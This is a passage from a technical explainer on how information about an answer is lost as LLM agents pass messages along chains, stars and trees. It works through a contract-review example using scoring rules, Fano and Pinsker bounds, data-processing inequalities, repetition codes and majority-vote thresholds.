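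For the 0–1 loss, this divergence is zero unless the message changes which answer looks best. In the running example, that happens only when the hop flips the verdict. The decider then picks an answer with a posterior of 10% instead of one with 90%, which raises its expected loss by 0.8. The hop flips the verdict in a tenth of cases, so the average increase is 0.08, which matches the rise in the error rate from 10% to 18%.

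The scoring rule built from the 0–1 loss is proper but not strictly proper, since 51% and 99% lead to the same guess. A message can therefore distort the posterior badly without changing accuracy, as the bare verdict did with the clear and murky files. If the reader is 99% sure of its verdict on half the files and 60% sure on the other half, a decider that receives only the verdict is right 79.5% of the time, just like the reader. But its log loss is 0.732 bits, compared with 0.526 for the full posterior. The difference of 0.206 bits is almost as much as the noisy hop destroyed, and a test that counts only correct answers would not detect it.

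The missing strength mattered earlier because one mistake cost 20 times as much as the other. It also matters when both mistakes cost the same, if the company can ask a lawyer instead of guessing. If the lawyer is always right and charges a tenth of the cost of a mistake, a company with the full posterior would ask only about the uncertain half of the files and accept a 1% risk of error on the rest. Taking the cost of a mistake as 1, its average cost would be 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.055. With only the verdict, the company cannot tell which files are uncertain. Guessing would carry a 20.5% risk of error, which is worse than the fee, so it asks every time and pays 0.1.

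*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives a medical example of the same problem. A classifier assigns a 60% risk of cancer to a group of people, and 60% of them do have cancer. But if everyone in one half of the group has cancer and only 20% of the other half do, the 60% score is wrong for every person in the group.

### From bits to error rates

Two classical inequalities connect log loss to accuracy. The one that Fano proposed in 1952 and formally published in 1961, according to *Analytical Bounds between Entropy and Error Probability in Binary Classifications* (2012), limits accuracy by the uncertainty that remains. If e is the error rate of a guess based on M, and there are n possible answers, then

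H(Y | M) ≤ h(e) + e log(n − 1),

where h(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no question with probabilities e and 1 − e. *Quantum information theory* gives a short proof, which splits the remaining uncertainty in two. Whether the guess is wrong accounts for at most h(e). If it is wrong, which happens with probability e, the true answer is one of the n − 1 others, and that accounts for at most log(n − 1).

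With four options and 1 bit of uncertainty left, for instance, any guess will be wrong at least about 19% of the time. A common shortcut replaces h(e) with 1 bit and n − 1 with n. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) advises against it for yes-or-no questions, where it is useless because the uncertainty never exceeds 1 bit.

In the bare-verdict example, the full posterior leaves 0.526 bits of uncertainty, so Fano's inequality allows an error rate as low as 11.9%. The bare verdict leaves 0.732 bits, which raises this minimum to 20.5%. The actual error rate is 20.5% in both cases, so the bare verdict does not make the decisions less accurate. Even with the full posterior, the reader could not have reached 11.9%, because the reader's uncertainty was spread so unevenly across the files.

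The error rate of the best guess also has an upper limit, equal to half the remaining uncertainty in bits. *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing* (2017) attributes this result to Baladová, to Chu and Chueh, and to Hellman and Raviv. The error rate is therefore at most 26.3% with the full posterior and at most 36.6% with the bare verdict. The two ranges of possible error rates overlap, so the uncertainty before and after a handoff is not enough to determine whether accuracy fell.

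*Pinsker's inequality* bounds the fall itself. It states that the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities add up to at most the square root of twice their Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence has to be in *nats*, the unit that goes with natural logarithms (1 bit is 0.693 nats). A decider that trusts π_M may overrate the answer it picks and underrate the one it should have picked, and its loss cannot exceed those two errors added together. Since an average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average, it follows that

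accuracy lost ≤ √(2 · I(Y; H | M)).

For the noisy hop, I(Y; H | M) is 0.146 nats, and the bound is 54 percentage points. The actual loss is 8.

A better argument halves the bound. It compares a decider who has the true file with an imitator who has only the message. The imitator picks a file at random, each with its probability given the message, and acts as if that file were the true one. The best use of the message is at least as good as this. On average, the imitator's loss exceeds the decider's by at most half the sum of the absolute differences between the posterior given the file and the posterior given the message. This gives the bound √(I(Y; H | M)/2), which Györfi and colleagues established for every loss that lies between 0 and 1. Omanwar, Alajaji and Linder (2025), in *Bounds on the Excess Minimum Risk via Generalized Information Divergence Measures*, extend it to a family of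 bounds based on other measures of divergence, some of which are tighter in their numerical examples.

| | One noisy hop | Verdict without its strength |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate with the full evidence | 10% | 20.5% |
| Error rate with the message | 18% | 20.5% |
| Accuracy lost | 8 points | 0 points |
| Communication loss under log loss | 0.211 bits | 0.206 bits |
| Bound √(2I) on the accuracy lost | 54.1 points | 53.4 points |
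| Bound √(I/2) on the accuracy lost | 27.0 points | 26.7 points |

Even the better bound is more than three times the true loss for the noisy hop. Part of the gap comes from the imitator, which loses 14.4 points where a sensible decider loses 8. Applying Pinsker's inequality to each case separately would raise the 14.4 to 17.9, and averaging the divergences before taking the root raises it to 27. Any bound that depends only on the number of bits lost must be somewhat loose, because losing nearly the same number of bits lowers the score by 8 points in one column and not at all in the other.

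The bound is more useful when the writer of a message does not know which decision the message will inform, because the bound covers all losses between 0 and 1 at once. But ensuring that no such decision is worse by more than one percentage point requires a very small communication loss, below 0.0002 nats (about 0.0003 bits).

The same inequality also gives the minimum distortion that could explain a fall in accuracy. If an ideal decider's accuracy falls by 8 points, the message must have lost at least 2 × 0.08² = 0.0128 nats of information, or 0.018 bits. The noisy hop lost more than ten times that, so the bound is loose. The inference is even weaker with a real decider, which might have lost the 8 points by misreading an undistorted message.

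### The premises behind the identity

Ao and colleagues assume a finite set of answers, so a posterior is a list of probabilities. This suits a multiple-choice test or the question of whether a company may leave a contract. For a quantity such as the damages a court would award, other proper scores can be used, and Bröcker lists one that compares whole probability curves. The theorem is much harder to apply to an agent that writes a program or plans a journey, because nobody can list all the acceptable results and give each a probability. One can instead ask whether the program will pass its tests, but the distortion then concerns only that question.

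The theorem also assumes a receiver that knows how its messages come about. Suppose the decider in the running example has never heard of the hop and takes every verdict to be 90% reliable. Its expected log loss is then 0.723 bits, where a well-informed decider would have 0.680. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, show that the expected score under any proper rule splits into three parts in this way:

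- 0.469 bits of uncertainty that remains even with the full evidence,
- 0.211 bits of communication loss,
- 0.043 bits of *miscalibration*, the penalty for reporting 90% when the verdicts are right only 82% of the time.

The two losses have different remedies. Someone who keeps a record of past verdicts can teach the decider to say 82%, which removes the 0.043-bit loss. Adjusting the decider's numbers can't recover the 0.211 bits, which requires a better message. Good calibration also doesn't show that a message is informative. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado consider evidence that makes the answer either 90% or 10% likely, as in the running example, and a score that is always 50%. The score is perfectly calibrated, since half the answers are yes, but it loses all 0.531 bits that the evidence provides about the answer.

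*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) points out that a language model that receives a message may misread the code in which it is written or draw a wrong conclusion from it. Xie and colleagues equate the benefit of a message with conditional mutual information only in the idealised case where the receiver makes the best possible use of it. For real agents, the posterior distortion measures the loss that the message makes unavoidable, and the receiver's own mistakes add to that loss.

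Beliefs are also hard to observe. Ao and colleagues estimate them from the probabilities a model gives to the tokens A, B, C and D just before it answers a question, and they acknowledge that these are not posteriors in the sense of the theorem. Using these probabilities in place of posteriors can make an improvement look like a loss. Suppose the reader is 99% sure of verdicts that are right 90% of the time, and the next agent sensibly lowers this confidence to 90%. The divergence between the two beliefs is 0.10 bits, which looks like damage done by the handoff, even though the log loss has fallen from 0.677 to 0.469 bits.

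When agents hold different evidence, passing on their beliefs may not be enough, even if those beliefs are exact and calibrated. Suppose two agents each read one clause of the contract, and the company may leave only if both clauses use the same definition of "breach". Each clause uses one of two equally common definitions, chosen independently, so each agent alone can only report a 50% chance that the company may leave. Both reports are correct, but the decider learns nothing from them, although the two clauses together would have settled the question. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* treats this loss as inherent in reporting probabilities. The loss disappears when the agents' private observations are independent given the answer and whatever they share, which is much the same condition that makes multiplying their probabilities exact.

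### Message length, number of roles and number of rounds

Studies of agent systems often describe communication by the length of the transcript, the number of roles or the number of rounds. Ao and colleagues object that none of these appears in the theorem, which depends only on the two posteriors. A ten-page summary that omits the amendment may leave the decider doing little better than guessing. Two extra agents that forward the contract unchanged add two roles and two hops but no distortion. How losses accumulate over successive hops is a separate calculation, but it too depends only on how each hop changes the posterior.

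A message's length limits how much information it can carry. If the evidence identifies one of 1,024 equally likely suppliers, a one-bit message must lose at least 9 of the 10 bits. But a longer message helps only if the writer uses the extra length for information relevant to the answer.

Distortion is harder to measure than length because nobody knows the true posteriors, but outcomes can reveal part of it. Perez-Lebel and colleagues developed a method for classifiers that groups cases with the same score, divides each group by some feature of the original data, and compares how often the answer is yes in each part. They found grouping loss this way in widely used image and language networks, notably on data unlike their training data. In the contract pipeline, the method would start with every case in which the decider received "yes, 70%". Suppose that half of these files contain a late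 amendment, and that the company could in fact leave in 60% of the files with an amendment and 80% of those without. Then the message has lost information from the file, and the Brier distortion in these cases is at least 2 × 0.1² = 0.02. It may be larger, since a finer division could expose further differences.

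## How losses add up along a chain of agents

In a pipeline with several hops, each agent can lose part of what its predecessor passed on. If every agent works only from the message it receives, the pipeline's total communication loss is the sum of the losses at each hop. In the running example, most of the loss occurs in the first few hops, because little information is left to lose after them.

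### One term per hop

Let M_0 be the full evidence and M_1 to M_L the messages after each of L hops. Each agent writes its message from the previous one and from chance alone, so Y → M_0 → M_1 → … → M_L is a Markov chain. For such a chain, Ao and colleagues show that under log loss

V(M_L) − V(M_0) = I(Y; M_0 | M_1) + I(Y; M_1 | M_2) + … + I(Y; M_(L−1) | M_L).

The proof applies the theorem on posterior distortion to one hop at a time. Each message is a garbling of the one before it, so the Bayes risk rises at hop k by I(Y; M_(k−1) | M_k), the information about the answer that M_(k−1) would add to M_k. When we add up these increases, the intermediate Bayes risks cancel, leaving the last risk minus the first. Conditional mutual information is never negative, so no hop can make up for an earlier loss.

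In the running example, the evidence gives a verdict that is right 90% of the time, and each hop flips it 10% of the time.

| Hops | Accuracy | Information left (bits) | Lost at the latest hop (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0.531 | |
| 1 | 82% | 0.320 | 0.211 |
| 2 | 75.6% | 0.198 | 0.122 |
| 3 | 70.5% | 0.125 | 0.074 |
| 5 | 63.1% | 0.050 | 0.029 |
| 10 | 54.3% | 0.005 | 0.003 |

The first three hops destroy just over three quarters of the information. The theorem covers all proper scoring rules, so the same argument works for any of them. Under the Brier score, the losses at the first three hops are 0.115, 0.074 and 0.047, and the loss at each hop is exactly 64% of the loss at the one before.

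The information lost at a hop depends on the hop's position in the chain as well as its error rate. Suppose one hop flips the verdict 10% of the time and another flips it 30% of the time. In either order, the final accuracy is 62.8% and the two hops together lose 0.483 bits. The 10% hop accounts for 0.211 of those bits if it comes first, but only 0.027 if it comes second. Repairing it would raise the accuracy to 66% in both cases. Ranking the agents in a pipeline by the information lost at each step therefore tends to overstate the faults of the early ones.

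The identity also assumes that each agent after the first sees only the previous agent's message. If the third agent can reread the contract, it may recover an amendment that the second agent dropped, and the Bayes risk can fall from one step to the next.

### Why later hops cost less

The accuracy of a verdict can be written as (1 + μ)/2, where μ is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a verdict that is certain to be correct. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026) call μ the *bias* in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* and use it to work out when a team beats a single agent with the same budget. A hop with flip rate e reverses the verdict with probability e and otherwise keeps it, so the new bias is (1 − e)μ − eμ = (1 − 2e)μ.

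With a flip rate of 10%, each hop multiplies the bias by 0.8. Over three hops, the verdict's lead over a coin toss shrinks from 40 percentage points to 32, 25.6 and then 20.5, and accuracy decays exponentially towards 50% as the chain grows. Information shrinks faster than the bias. A verdict only slightly better than a coin toss carries about 0.72μ² bits, where μ is the bias, so each hop multiplies its information by about 0.64.

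The ordinary data-processing inequality guarantees only that a hop adds no information. A *strong data-processing inequality* also sets a minimum on the share that the hop destroys:

I(Y; M_k) ≤ η · I(Y; M_(k−1)).

The contraction factor η is the largest share of information that can survive a hop, whatever the question and however the sender encodes the answer (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2015, *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*). For a symmetric flip rate e, η = (1 − 2e)², a result Polyanskiy and Wu trace to Ahlswede and Gács (1976). At a flip rate of 10%, every hop destroys at least 36% of the remaining information. Starting from 0.531 bits, at most 0.64¹⁰ × 0.531 = 0.0061 bits can remain after ten hops, and the actual figure is 0.0053. If each hop carries only one bit with this flip rate, no processing by the agents in between can beat the bound.

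The first hop in the example destroys 40% of the information, which is more than the minimum. It would destroy 47% if the verdict had been certain to begin with. Polyanskiy and Wu plot the most information that can survive a hop against the amount that arrives. The surviving share is largest when very little arrives, and the factor η is the limit of that share as the amount arriving approaches zero.

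Messages richer than yes or no require a more general measure. *Dobrushin's coefficient* is the largest gap, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the sets of message probabilities that any two inputs to a hop produce. The factor η is never larger than this coefficient. If a summariser writes the same empty sentence 5% of the time whatever it has read, the coefficient is at most 0.95, so ten such hops preserve at most 60% of the information and twenty at most 36%.

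A hop does not always lose information. If two inputs can never lead to the same message, η is 1, and agents can use those inputs to send a yes or a no across any number of such hops. A program that copies a yes-or-no field from one record to the next is such a hop, even if a language model rewrites the rest of the text.

The curve in the example is smooth because we assumed the same flip rate at every hop. Real agents may behave differently, since a second summariser might leave an already short paragraph almost untouched. In Ao and colleagues' relay experiments, accuracy follows a less regular curve.

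Contraction can also be useful, because it shrinks old mistakes along with old information. Polyanskiy and Wu recount a result by Boyen and Koller about an observer that tracks a changing situation and, to save memory, keeps only an approximation of its beliefs after each step. Random changes in the situation make old beliefs, and the errors in them, matter less. If each approximation adds an error of 0.01 and each step shrinks the existing error to 64% of its size, the total never exceeds 0.01/(1 − 0.64), or about 0.028. An agent that keeps receiving new observations, such as one that monitors a negotiation and rewrites its notes every day, can therefore keep compressing its notes without its error growing past a fixed limit, provided that the situation changes enough for old errors to fade.

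### Passing on an estimate

Losses accumulate differently when agents pass on a number. In the model of Liu and colleagues, each hop adds a random error that is zero on average, independent of the earlier errors, and has variance σ². If the first estimate has a mean squared error of v_0, then after L hops

v(L) = v_0 + Lσ².

The squared error grows by the same amount at every hop, so the typical error grows roughly with the square root of the number of hops. Suppose the first agent estimates the damages a court would award with a typical error of $30,000, and each hop adds an independent error of $20,000. The typical error is then about $36,000 after one hop, $46,000 after three and $70,000 after ten.

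This formula assumes that the last agent takes the number at face value. Suppose awards of this kind vary around a known average with a standard deviation of $60,000. From the seventh hop on, the agent would be more accurate if it ignored the message and reported the average than if it took the message at face value. If all the quantities follow bell curves, the best estimate after ten hops gives the message a weight of 42% and the average a weight of 58%, for a typical error of about $46,000. The Bayes risk levels off because it can never exceed the risk of having no message. Liu and colleagues' straight line cannot continue indefinitely either, because they place the true value between 0 and 1, and two numbers in that range differ by at most 1.

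The estimate nevertheless keeps a much larger share of its information than the verdict did. Under the same assumptions, it starts with 1.16 bits about the award and still has 0.40 bits after ten hops, about a third, compared with only 1% for the verdict. Over a long chain, the information in the estimate falls roughly as 1/L because each new error is small relative to the errors already present, whereas every flip in a chain of yes-or-no messages can reverse the verdict.

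Relays can slow the decline further by processing the signals they receive instead of only forwarding them. *Information Theory of Molecular Communication* (2016) reports a scheme for Gaussian channels, whose noise follows a bell curve, in which each relay compares the incoming signal with a threshold and uses the result to choose what to send. Over m hops, the information falls as log log m / log m instead of the faster 1/m. However, each relay needs a threshold suited to its position in the chain.

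### Agents in a line with evidence of their own

So far only the first agent has seen evidence. Engineers who study sensor networks have long asked what happens if every agent in the line also makes an observation, a problem known as *tandem detection*. Papastavrou and Athans (1989), in *Distributed Detection by a Large Team of Sensors in Tandem*, give each agent one independent observation of the same kind and a one-bit message from its predecessor. The agent combines the two into a one-bit message for its successor, and the last agent decides. The links are free of noise.

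Papastavrou and Athans prove that the error vanishes as the line grows only if single observations can be arbitrarily conclusive. The *likelihood ratio* of an observation is how many times more probable it is under one answer than under the other. If this ratio has an upper limit and a lower limit above zero, the error stays above some positive level however many agents join, even though the team collects unlimited evidence.

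Papastavrou and Athans work out the case in which each observation favours the true answer by odds of a to 1 and both answers are equally likely beforehand. A single agent errs with probability 1/(a + 1), and an infinitely long line with probability

(0.5a + 1)/(a² + a + 1).

Verdicts that are right 90% of the time correspond to a = 9, so one agent errs 10% of the time and an infinite line errs 6.04% of the time. A line approaches this limit if its agents alternate between two rules. The second agent reports yes only if its own verdict and the incoming message are both yes, the third reports yes if either is, and so on. The error falls to 6.4% with three agents and 6.1% with five. If three agents instead sent their verdicts to a single decider, a majority vote would err only 2.8% of the time, less than half as often as the infinite line.

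According to Papastavrou and Athans, later observations stop mattering because at some point the verdict an agent receives is more reliable than any single observation. Every agent from then on passes that verdict along, regardless of its own observation. If agents let their own evidence overrule the verdict, they would sometimes discard a well-supported one, since one bit does not show how much support it has. Papastavrou and Athans advise organisations to grow by adding members in parallel more than in a line.

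The best rules also require some agents to give up accuracy. The second agent in the alternating scheme errs 10% of the time, no less than if it had worked alone, but the third agent can partly correct its errors. Papastavrou and Athans also consider agents that each minimise the error of their own report, which they think describes human organisations better. The error then vanishes only if observations can be arbitrarily conclusive in favour of either answer, whereas under the best rules they need to be so for only one answer. Prompting every agent in a pipeline for its most accurate answer sets up something close to this scheme of individual minimisation.

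Limited memory causes much the same trouble for a single learner. In *Learning with Finite Memory* (Hellman and Cover, 1970), a learner sees an endless series of independent observations but can remember only which of m states it is in, and it updates this state by a fixed rule. Let γ be the highest possible likelihood ratio divided by the lowest. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, the formula for the lowest long-run error simplifies to

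P* = 1/(γ^((m−1)/2) + 1).

For verdicts that are right 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio is either 9 or 1/9, so γ is 81. With two states the error cannot fall below 10%, the same as with a single observation. Three states lower this limit to 1.2%, and four to 0.14%. The two-state learner does worse than the line with one-bit messages because its fixed rule cannot alternate. A pipeline that gives every agent the same prompt has a similar limitation.

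Judging by these figures, a small addition to the message can improve accuracy more than many additional agents. With a third message, which could mean "undecided", the agents can delay a verdict until the evidence has built up. Papastavrou and Athans note that a scheme from the literature on finite memory could be adapted so that the error of an infinite line always goes to zero, provided that there is one more possible message than answers.

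Even when observations can be arbitrarily conclusive, error falls slowly as a line of agents grows longer. In *Data Fusion Trees for Detection* (2008), Tay, Tsitsiklis and Win prove that error falls exponentially with the number of agents in trees of limited height, but they remark that lines do not seem to share this property. Tay and others later showed that error along a line in general falls more slowly than exponentially, according to *Hypothesis Testing in Feedforward Networks with Broadcast Failures* (Zhang, Chong and colleagues, 2012).

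Zhang, Chong and their co-authors add noise to the links between agents. If each agent hears only a limited number of its immediate predecessors, the error cannot go to zero, even when single observations can be arbitrarily conclusive. For example, if each message has a 10% chance of getting lost and an agent alone errs 10% of the time, an agent that hears only its immediate predecessor must rely on its own observation 10% of the time, so its error rate is at least 1%. If the number of predecessors each agent can hear keeps growing with the chain, some messages will get through, and the error can go to zero. When links flip messages instead of losing them, the error can still go to zero if every agent hears all its predecessors and the flip rates stay a fixed distance from 50%. For a pipeline of language models, this favours a shared record of every agent's verdict over a message that each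 agent overwrites.

### Protecting messages with redundancy

The exponential decay in the running example assumes that agents send a verdict once and accept whatever arrives. Shannon's coding theorem shows that a sender can make the chance of error arbitrarily small by adding redundancy to long blocks of data, as long as it sends at a rate below the noisy channel's *capacity*. A channel that flips 10% of bits has a capacity of 0.531 bits per transmission, so in the limit of long blocks, about 1.9 transmissions are enough for each bit of content.

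Capacity also doesn't have to shrink as hops accumulate. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) explain in *Capacity Scalability of Line Networks with Batched Codes* that a line can carry as much as its weakest link if every relay can decode a block, correct the errors and encode it again. This is consistent with the serial identity because the losses still add up, but redundancy can make each of them very small.

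The simplest code is repetition, in which each agent sends its verdict several times and the next agent takes the majority. If each agent sends three copies and the hop flips each one independently with probability 10%, the majority differs from the verdict sent only when at least two copies are flipped. This happens with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. The flip rate therefore falls from 10% to 2.8%, and the bias is multiplied by 0.944 per hop instead of 0.8. After three hops the accuracy is (1 + 0.8 × 0.944³)/2 = 83.6%, compared with 70.5% without repetition.

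| Copies per hop | Effective flip rate | Accuracy after 3 hops | Accuracy after 10 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 70.5% | 54.3% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 83.6% | 72.5% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 88.0% | 83.7% |
| 7 | 0.27% | 89.3% | 87.9% |

Sending more copies cannot raise the accuracy above 90%, because the evidence is wrong in a tenth of cases. Accuracy also depends on where the agents correct errors. If three separate chains carried the verdict across three hops and only the last agent took a majority vote, the accuracy would be 78.0%. Voting at every hop raises it to 83.6% with the same nine transmissions, because it corrects errors before they accumulate.

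Sending a fixed number of copies over each hop slows the loss of information but does not stop it. A bound that Polyanskiy and Wu derive from work by Evans and Schulman implies that n transmissions per hop preserve at most a share 1 − (1 − η)ⁿ of the information, whatever the code. At a flip rate of 10%, 1 − η is 0.36, so with three transmissions every hop destroys at least 0.36³, or 4.7%, of the remaining information. Yang and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of codes, the rate at which a chain can carry data falls exponentially with the number of hops if the block length stays fixed and no link can carry anything entirely without error. They also cite a result by Niesen, Fragouli and Tuninetti that block length and memory need to grow only with the logarithm of the number of hops to keep the rate constant. Doubling the length of an already long chain therefore requires only a few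 more copies per hop.

Redundancy does not have to slow the chain down much either. *Simple Coding Techniques for Many-Hop Relaying* (Ling and Scarlett, 2021) gives a protocol that carries one bit across a chain of noisy hops with a small error probability, in time proportional to the number of hops. *Optimal 1-bit Error Exponent for 2-hop Relaying with Binary-Input Channels* (Ling and Scarlett, 2023) gives a stronger result for two hops. Over a single hop that flips 10% of transmissions, each further transmission multiplies the error probability by about 0.6 once there have been many. Adding a second, identical hop leaves this long-run rate unchanged, provided that the relay starts sending before it has heard everything. If the relay instead listened for half the time and then sent for the other half, the chain would need about twice as long to reach the same error probability.

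### When redundancy does not help

The calculation for three copies assumes that the hop flips each copy independently, but a language model that misreads a double negative once may well misread it in all three copies. Suppose that 8 of the 10 percentage points in the flip rate come from wording that the next agent always misreads, and the other 2 come from independent errors. Three copies then lower the flip rate only to 8.1%. If each hop has trouble with different cases, the accuracy after three hops is 73.5%, 3 points better than with a single copy. Wording each copy differently might help, but only to the extent that different wordings cause different mistakes.

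Redundancy also cannot restore what the writer left out. If the summariser omits the late amendment, three copies of its paragraph will all lack it. Coding theory assumes that the sender knows what to transmit and the receiver knows the code, but a summariser has to choose what to include. When a message has a length limit, redundancy makes this problem worse, because each repeated sentence takes up space that could have been used to mention the amendment.

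Communication channels in software are rarely noisy. A program can copy a file any number of times without changing a character, so nearly all the loss arises when agents read and rewrite text. A short verdict is therefore easy to protect, since a program can copy it or the agents can repeat it in a few tokens. Protecting a long body of evidence that each agent has to condense is much harder.

Liu and colleagues count about 2m tokens for each hop with a message of m tokens, because one agent writes them and the next reads them. Three hops with a 200-token paragraph thus use about 1,200 tokens, and sending three copies at each hop raises this to 3,600. If the contract file is 3,000 tokens long, the last agent could have read the whole file using fewer tokens than the three copies require.

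## Many agents reporting at once: noise, shared errors and tree-shaped teams

A chain is fragile because each agent depends on a single message. A company could instead have many agents read the contract file and report to one decider, so some of their errors cancel out. But averaging and voting remove only the errors that agents make independently, and a decider can read only a limited number of reports. Arranging the agents in layers avoids this reading limit but adds more hops.

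Liu and colleagues built their January 2026 theory around this trade-off. In a *star*, every agent reports directly to the decider. In a *tree*, groups of b agents each report to a node, groups of b nodes report to a node above them, and so on up to the decider. Only the agents at the bottom, the *leaves*, see evidence. Four quantities determine how well such a team does:

- *Message fidelity* is the share of a vote's bias that survives a message of m tokens, which is 1 − 2e for a flip rate e. For numerical estimates, the corresponding quantity is the variance σ² of the error that a message adds.
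- *Shared-error correlation*, ρ, is 0 if agents err independently and approaches 1 if they always err together.
- The *context window*, W, is the number of tokens an agent can read, so no agent can take in more than W/m reports.
- The *budget*, B, covers the agents' own work and their messages.

### Averaging estimates

Suppose N agents each estimate the damages a court would award. Every estimate has a mean squared error of v_0, every message adds an independent error of variance σ², and the errors of any two estimates have correlation ρ. The squared error of the average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by N². There are N variances of v_0 + σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρv_0, so

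v_star = ρv_0 + [(1 − ρ)v_0 + σ²]/N.

Adding agents shrinks the second term but not the first. Even with perfect messages, a star's error cannot fall below ρv_0.

In a tree, each node does the same calculation with b reports. If the reports coming from layer t have squared error v_t before transmission, the next layer has

v_(t+1) = a·v_t + σ²/b, where a = ρ + (1 − ρ)/b.

Each layer shrinks the old error by the factor a and adds new channel noise. The two effects balance when v_(t+1) = v_t, which gives

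v* = σ² / ((b − 1)(1 − ρ)).

After L layers, the distance from this level is v_L − v* = a^L (v_0 − v*). Each layer therefore brings the tree's accuracy closer to v*, which improves the result if the leaves are less accurate than v* and worsens it if they are more accurate.

The table uses the figures from the chain of damage estimates, where the first error was typically $30,000 and each hop added $20,000. It also includes more accurate leaves, with a typical error of $10,000. The correlation is 0.2 and each node reads three reports.

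| Leaves | Star, leaf error $30,000 | Tree, leaf error $30,000 | Star, leaf error $10,000 | Tree, leaf error $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $23,500 | $23,500 | $13,400 | $13,400 |
| 9 | $17,400 | $19,800 | $8,600 | $14,700 |
| 27 | $14,900 | $17,800 | $6,100 | $15,300 |
| 81 | $13,900 | $16,800 | $5,100 | $15,600 |
| No limit | $13,400 | $15,800 | $4,500 | $15,800 |

With the better leaves, a tree of nine agents does worse than a tree of three. In the larger tree, each of the three nodes reporting to the decider has to work from three noisy reports, so its own estimate is off by $13,400. The agents reporting to the decider in the smaller tree are off by $10,000. Adding a layer improves accuracy here only if the messages get better or the groups get larger. With nine reports per node, v* corresponds to a typical error of $7,900.

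The tree formula makes the questionable assumption that siblings' errors have the same correlation ρ at every layer. If messages were perfect, the error of a deep tree would then vanish for any ρ below 1, while the error of a star would stay at ρv_0. Yet the decider in a star sees every leaf's estimate, so no tree built on the same leaves could be more accurate. The two formulas must therefore describe different teams: in the tree, agents in the same group share more of their errors than agents in distant branches.

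That might be reasonable if each group had its own model or its own documents. If all the leaves run on one model and share a single error, adding layers does not average it out, and the limit becomes ρv_0 + σ²/(b − 1). In the example with $30,000 errors, this is $19,500 instead of $15,800. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation may change with depth, but keep it constant to make the theory tractable.

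### The threshold for voting in layers

Yes-or-no votes behave differently from averages because a majority vote can turn a weak signal into a stronger one. Take three independent votes that are each right with probability p. The majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. In terms of the bias u, where p = (1 + u)/2, the majority has bias

(3u − u³)/2.

Near chance, u³ is negligible and the vote multiplies the bias by 1.5. The hop before the vote multiplies it by 1 − 2e, where e is the flip rate, so a whole layer multiplies a weak signal by 1.5(1 − 2e). This factor exceeds 1 only if e is below 1/6.

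For any odd number b of reports and any correlation, the gain per layer is

α = (1 − 2e)[ρ + (1 − ρ)g_b], with g_b = b · C(b − 1, (b − 1)/2) / 2^(b − 1).

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and g_b is the slope of the majority curve at chance, which is 1.5 for three reports, 1.875 for five and about 2.19 for seven. The formula comes from a simple model of shared error. With probability ρ, all the votes at a node are identical, so taking the majority adds nothing. Otherwise, the votes are independent.

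Liu and colleagues prove that if α is at most 1, a tree's accuracy falls towards 50% as layers are added, however good the leaves are. If α is greater than 1, accuracy approaches a fixed level above 50%, provided that the leaves are at least slightly better than chance. The proof relies on the majority curve being steepest at chance and flattening from there, which means that a layer that cannot amplify the weakest signal cannot amplify a stronger one.

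The table gives the flip rate at which α equals 1.

| Reports per node | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.7% | 14.3% | 10.0% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 23.3% | 20.6% | 15.2% | 7.4% |
| 7 | 27.1% | 24.4% | 18.6% | 9.6% |

Suppose every leaf is right 90% of the time, errors are independent and each node reads three votes. With a flip rate of 20%, accuracy drops to 83.2% after one layer, 74.5% after three and 60.5% after ten, when the tree has 59,049 leaves. With a flip rate of 10%, accuracy rises with each layer and approaches 94.2%.

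A tree-shaped team can meet the threshold condition and still be less accurate than a single leaf. If the flip rate is 10% and the correlation is 0.2, α is 1.12, but accuracy approaches only 88.3% over many layers, which is below the accuracy of the leaves. The threshold determines whether some signal survives many layers, so a designer also has to compare the team's remaining accuracy with that of one leaf alone.

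Amplification is also slow near the threshold. With leaves that are right 55% of the time, independent errors and a flip rate of 10%, five layers (243 leaves) raise accuracy to 62.1%. A star with the same leaves and noise would be right about 89% of the time. Every node in the tree discards the difference between a 2–1 and a 3–0 vote, whereas the star counts all the votes together. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend trees only where the context window is too small for a star.

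Liu and colleagues checked the threshold by simulating 50,000 cases with trees of 10 and 30 layers, varying the correlation from 0 to 0.8. Each node read five votes with a fidelity of 0.6, which is a flip rate of 20%, and the leaves were right 52.5% of the time. The results closely matched the formula and changed sharply around the predicted correlation of 0.24. Because the simulated agents followed the model's own rules, this confirms the mathematics but doesn't test the premises. They also point to similar patterns in a large 2025 experimental study of agent systems, but did not estimate the model's parameters from it.

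Pairwise correlation may be too crude a description of real votes, because it does not show how often most voters will be wrong together, and the value of extra voters depends on that. Suppose the votes that reach a decider are right 82% of the time and have a correlation of 0.2. In the model, a very large star then errs in 0.2 × 18% = 3.6% of cases. Now suppose instead that one case in seven is hard. Each vote is right 40% of the time on hard cases and 89% of the time on the rest, and votes are independent given the type of case. The average accuracy is still 82% and the correlation still about 0.2, but a very large majority vote now gets every hard case wrong and errs 14.3% of the time.

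### Noisy circuits and broadcasting on trees

John von Neumann met the threshold of 1/6 in *Probabilistic Logics*, published in 1956, while asking whether a machine built from unreliable parts could compute reliably. Animal brains seemed to manage it, as *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025) recounts, so von Neumann suspected that a machine could too. The basic part in this argument is a component that outputs the majority of three inputs and malfunctions with probability ε. If each input is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, the output is wrong with probability

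ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

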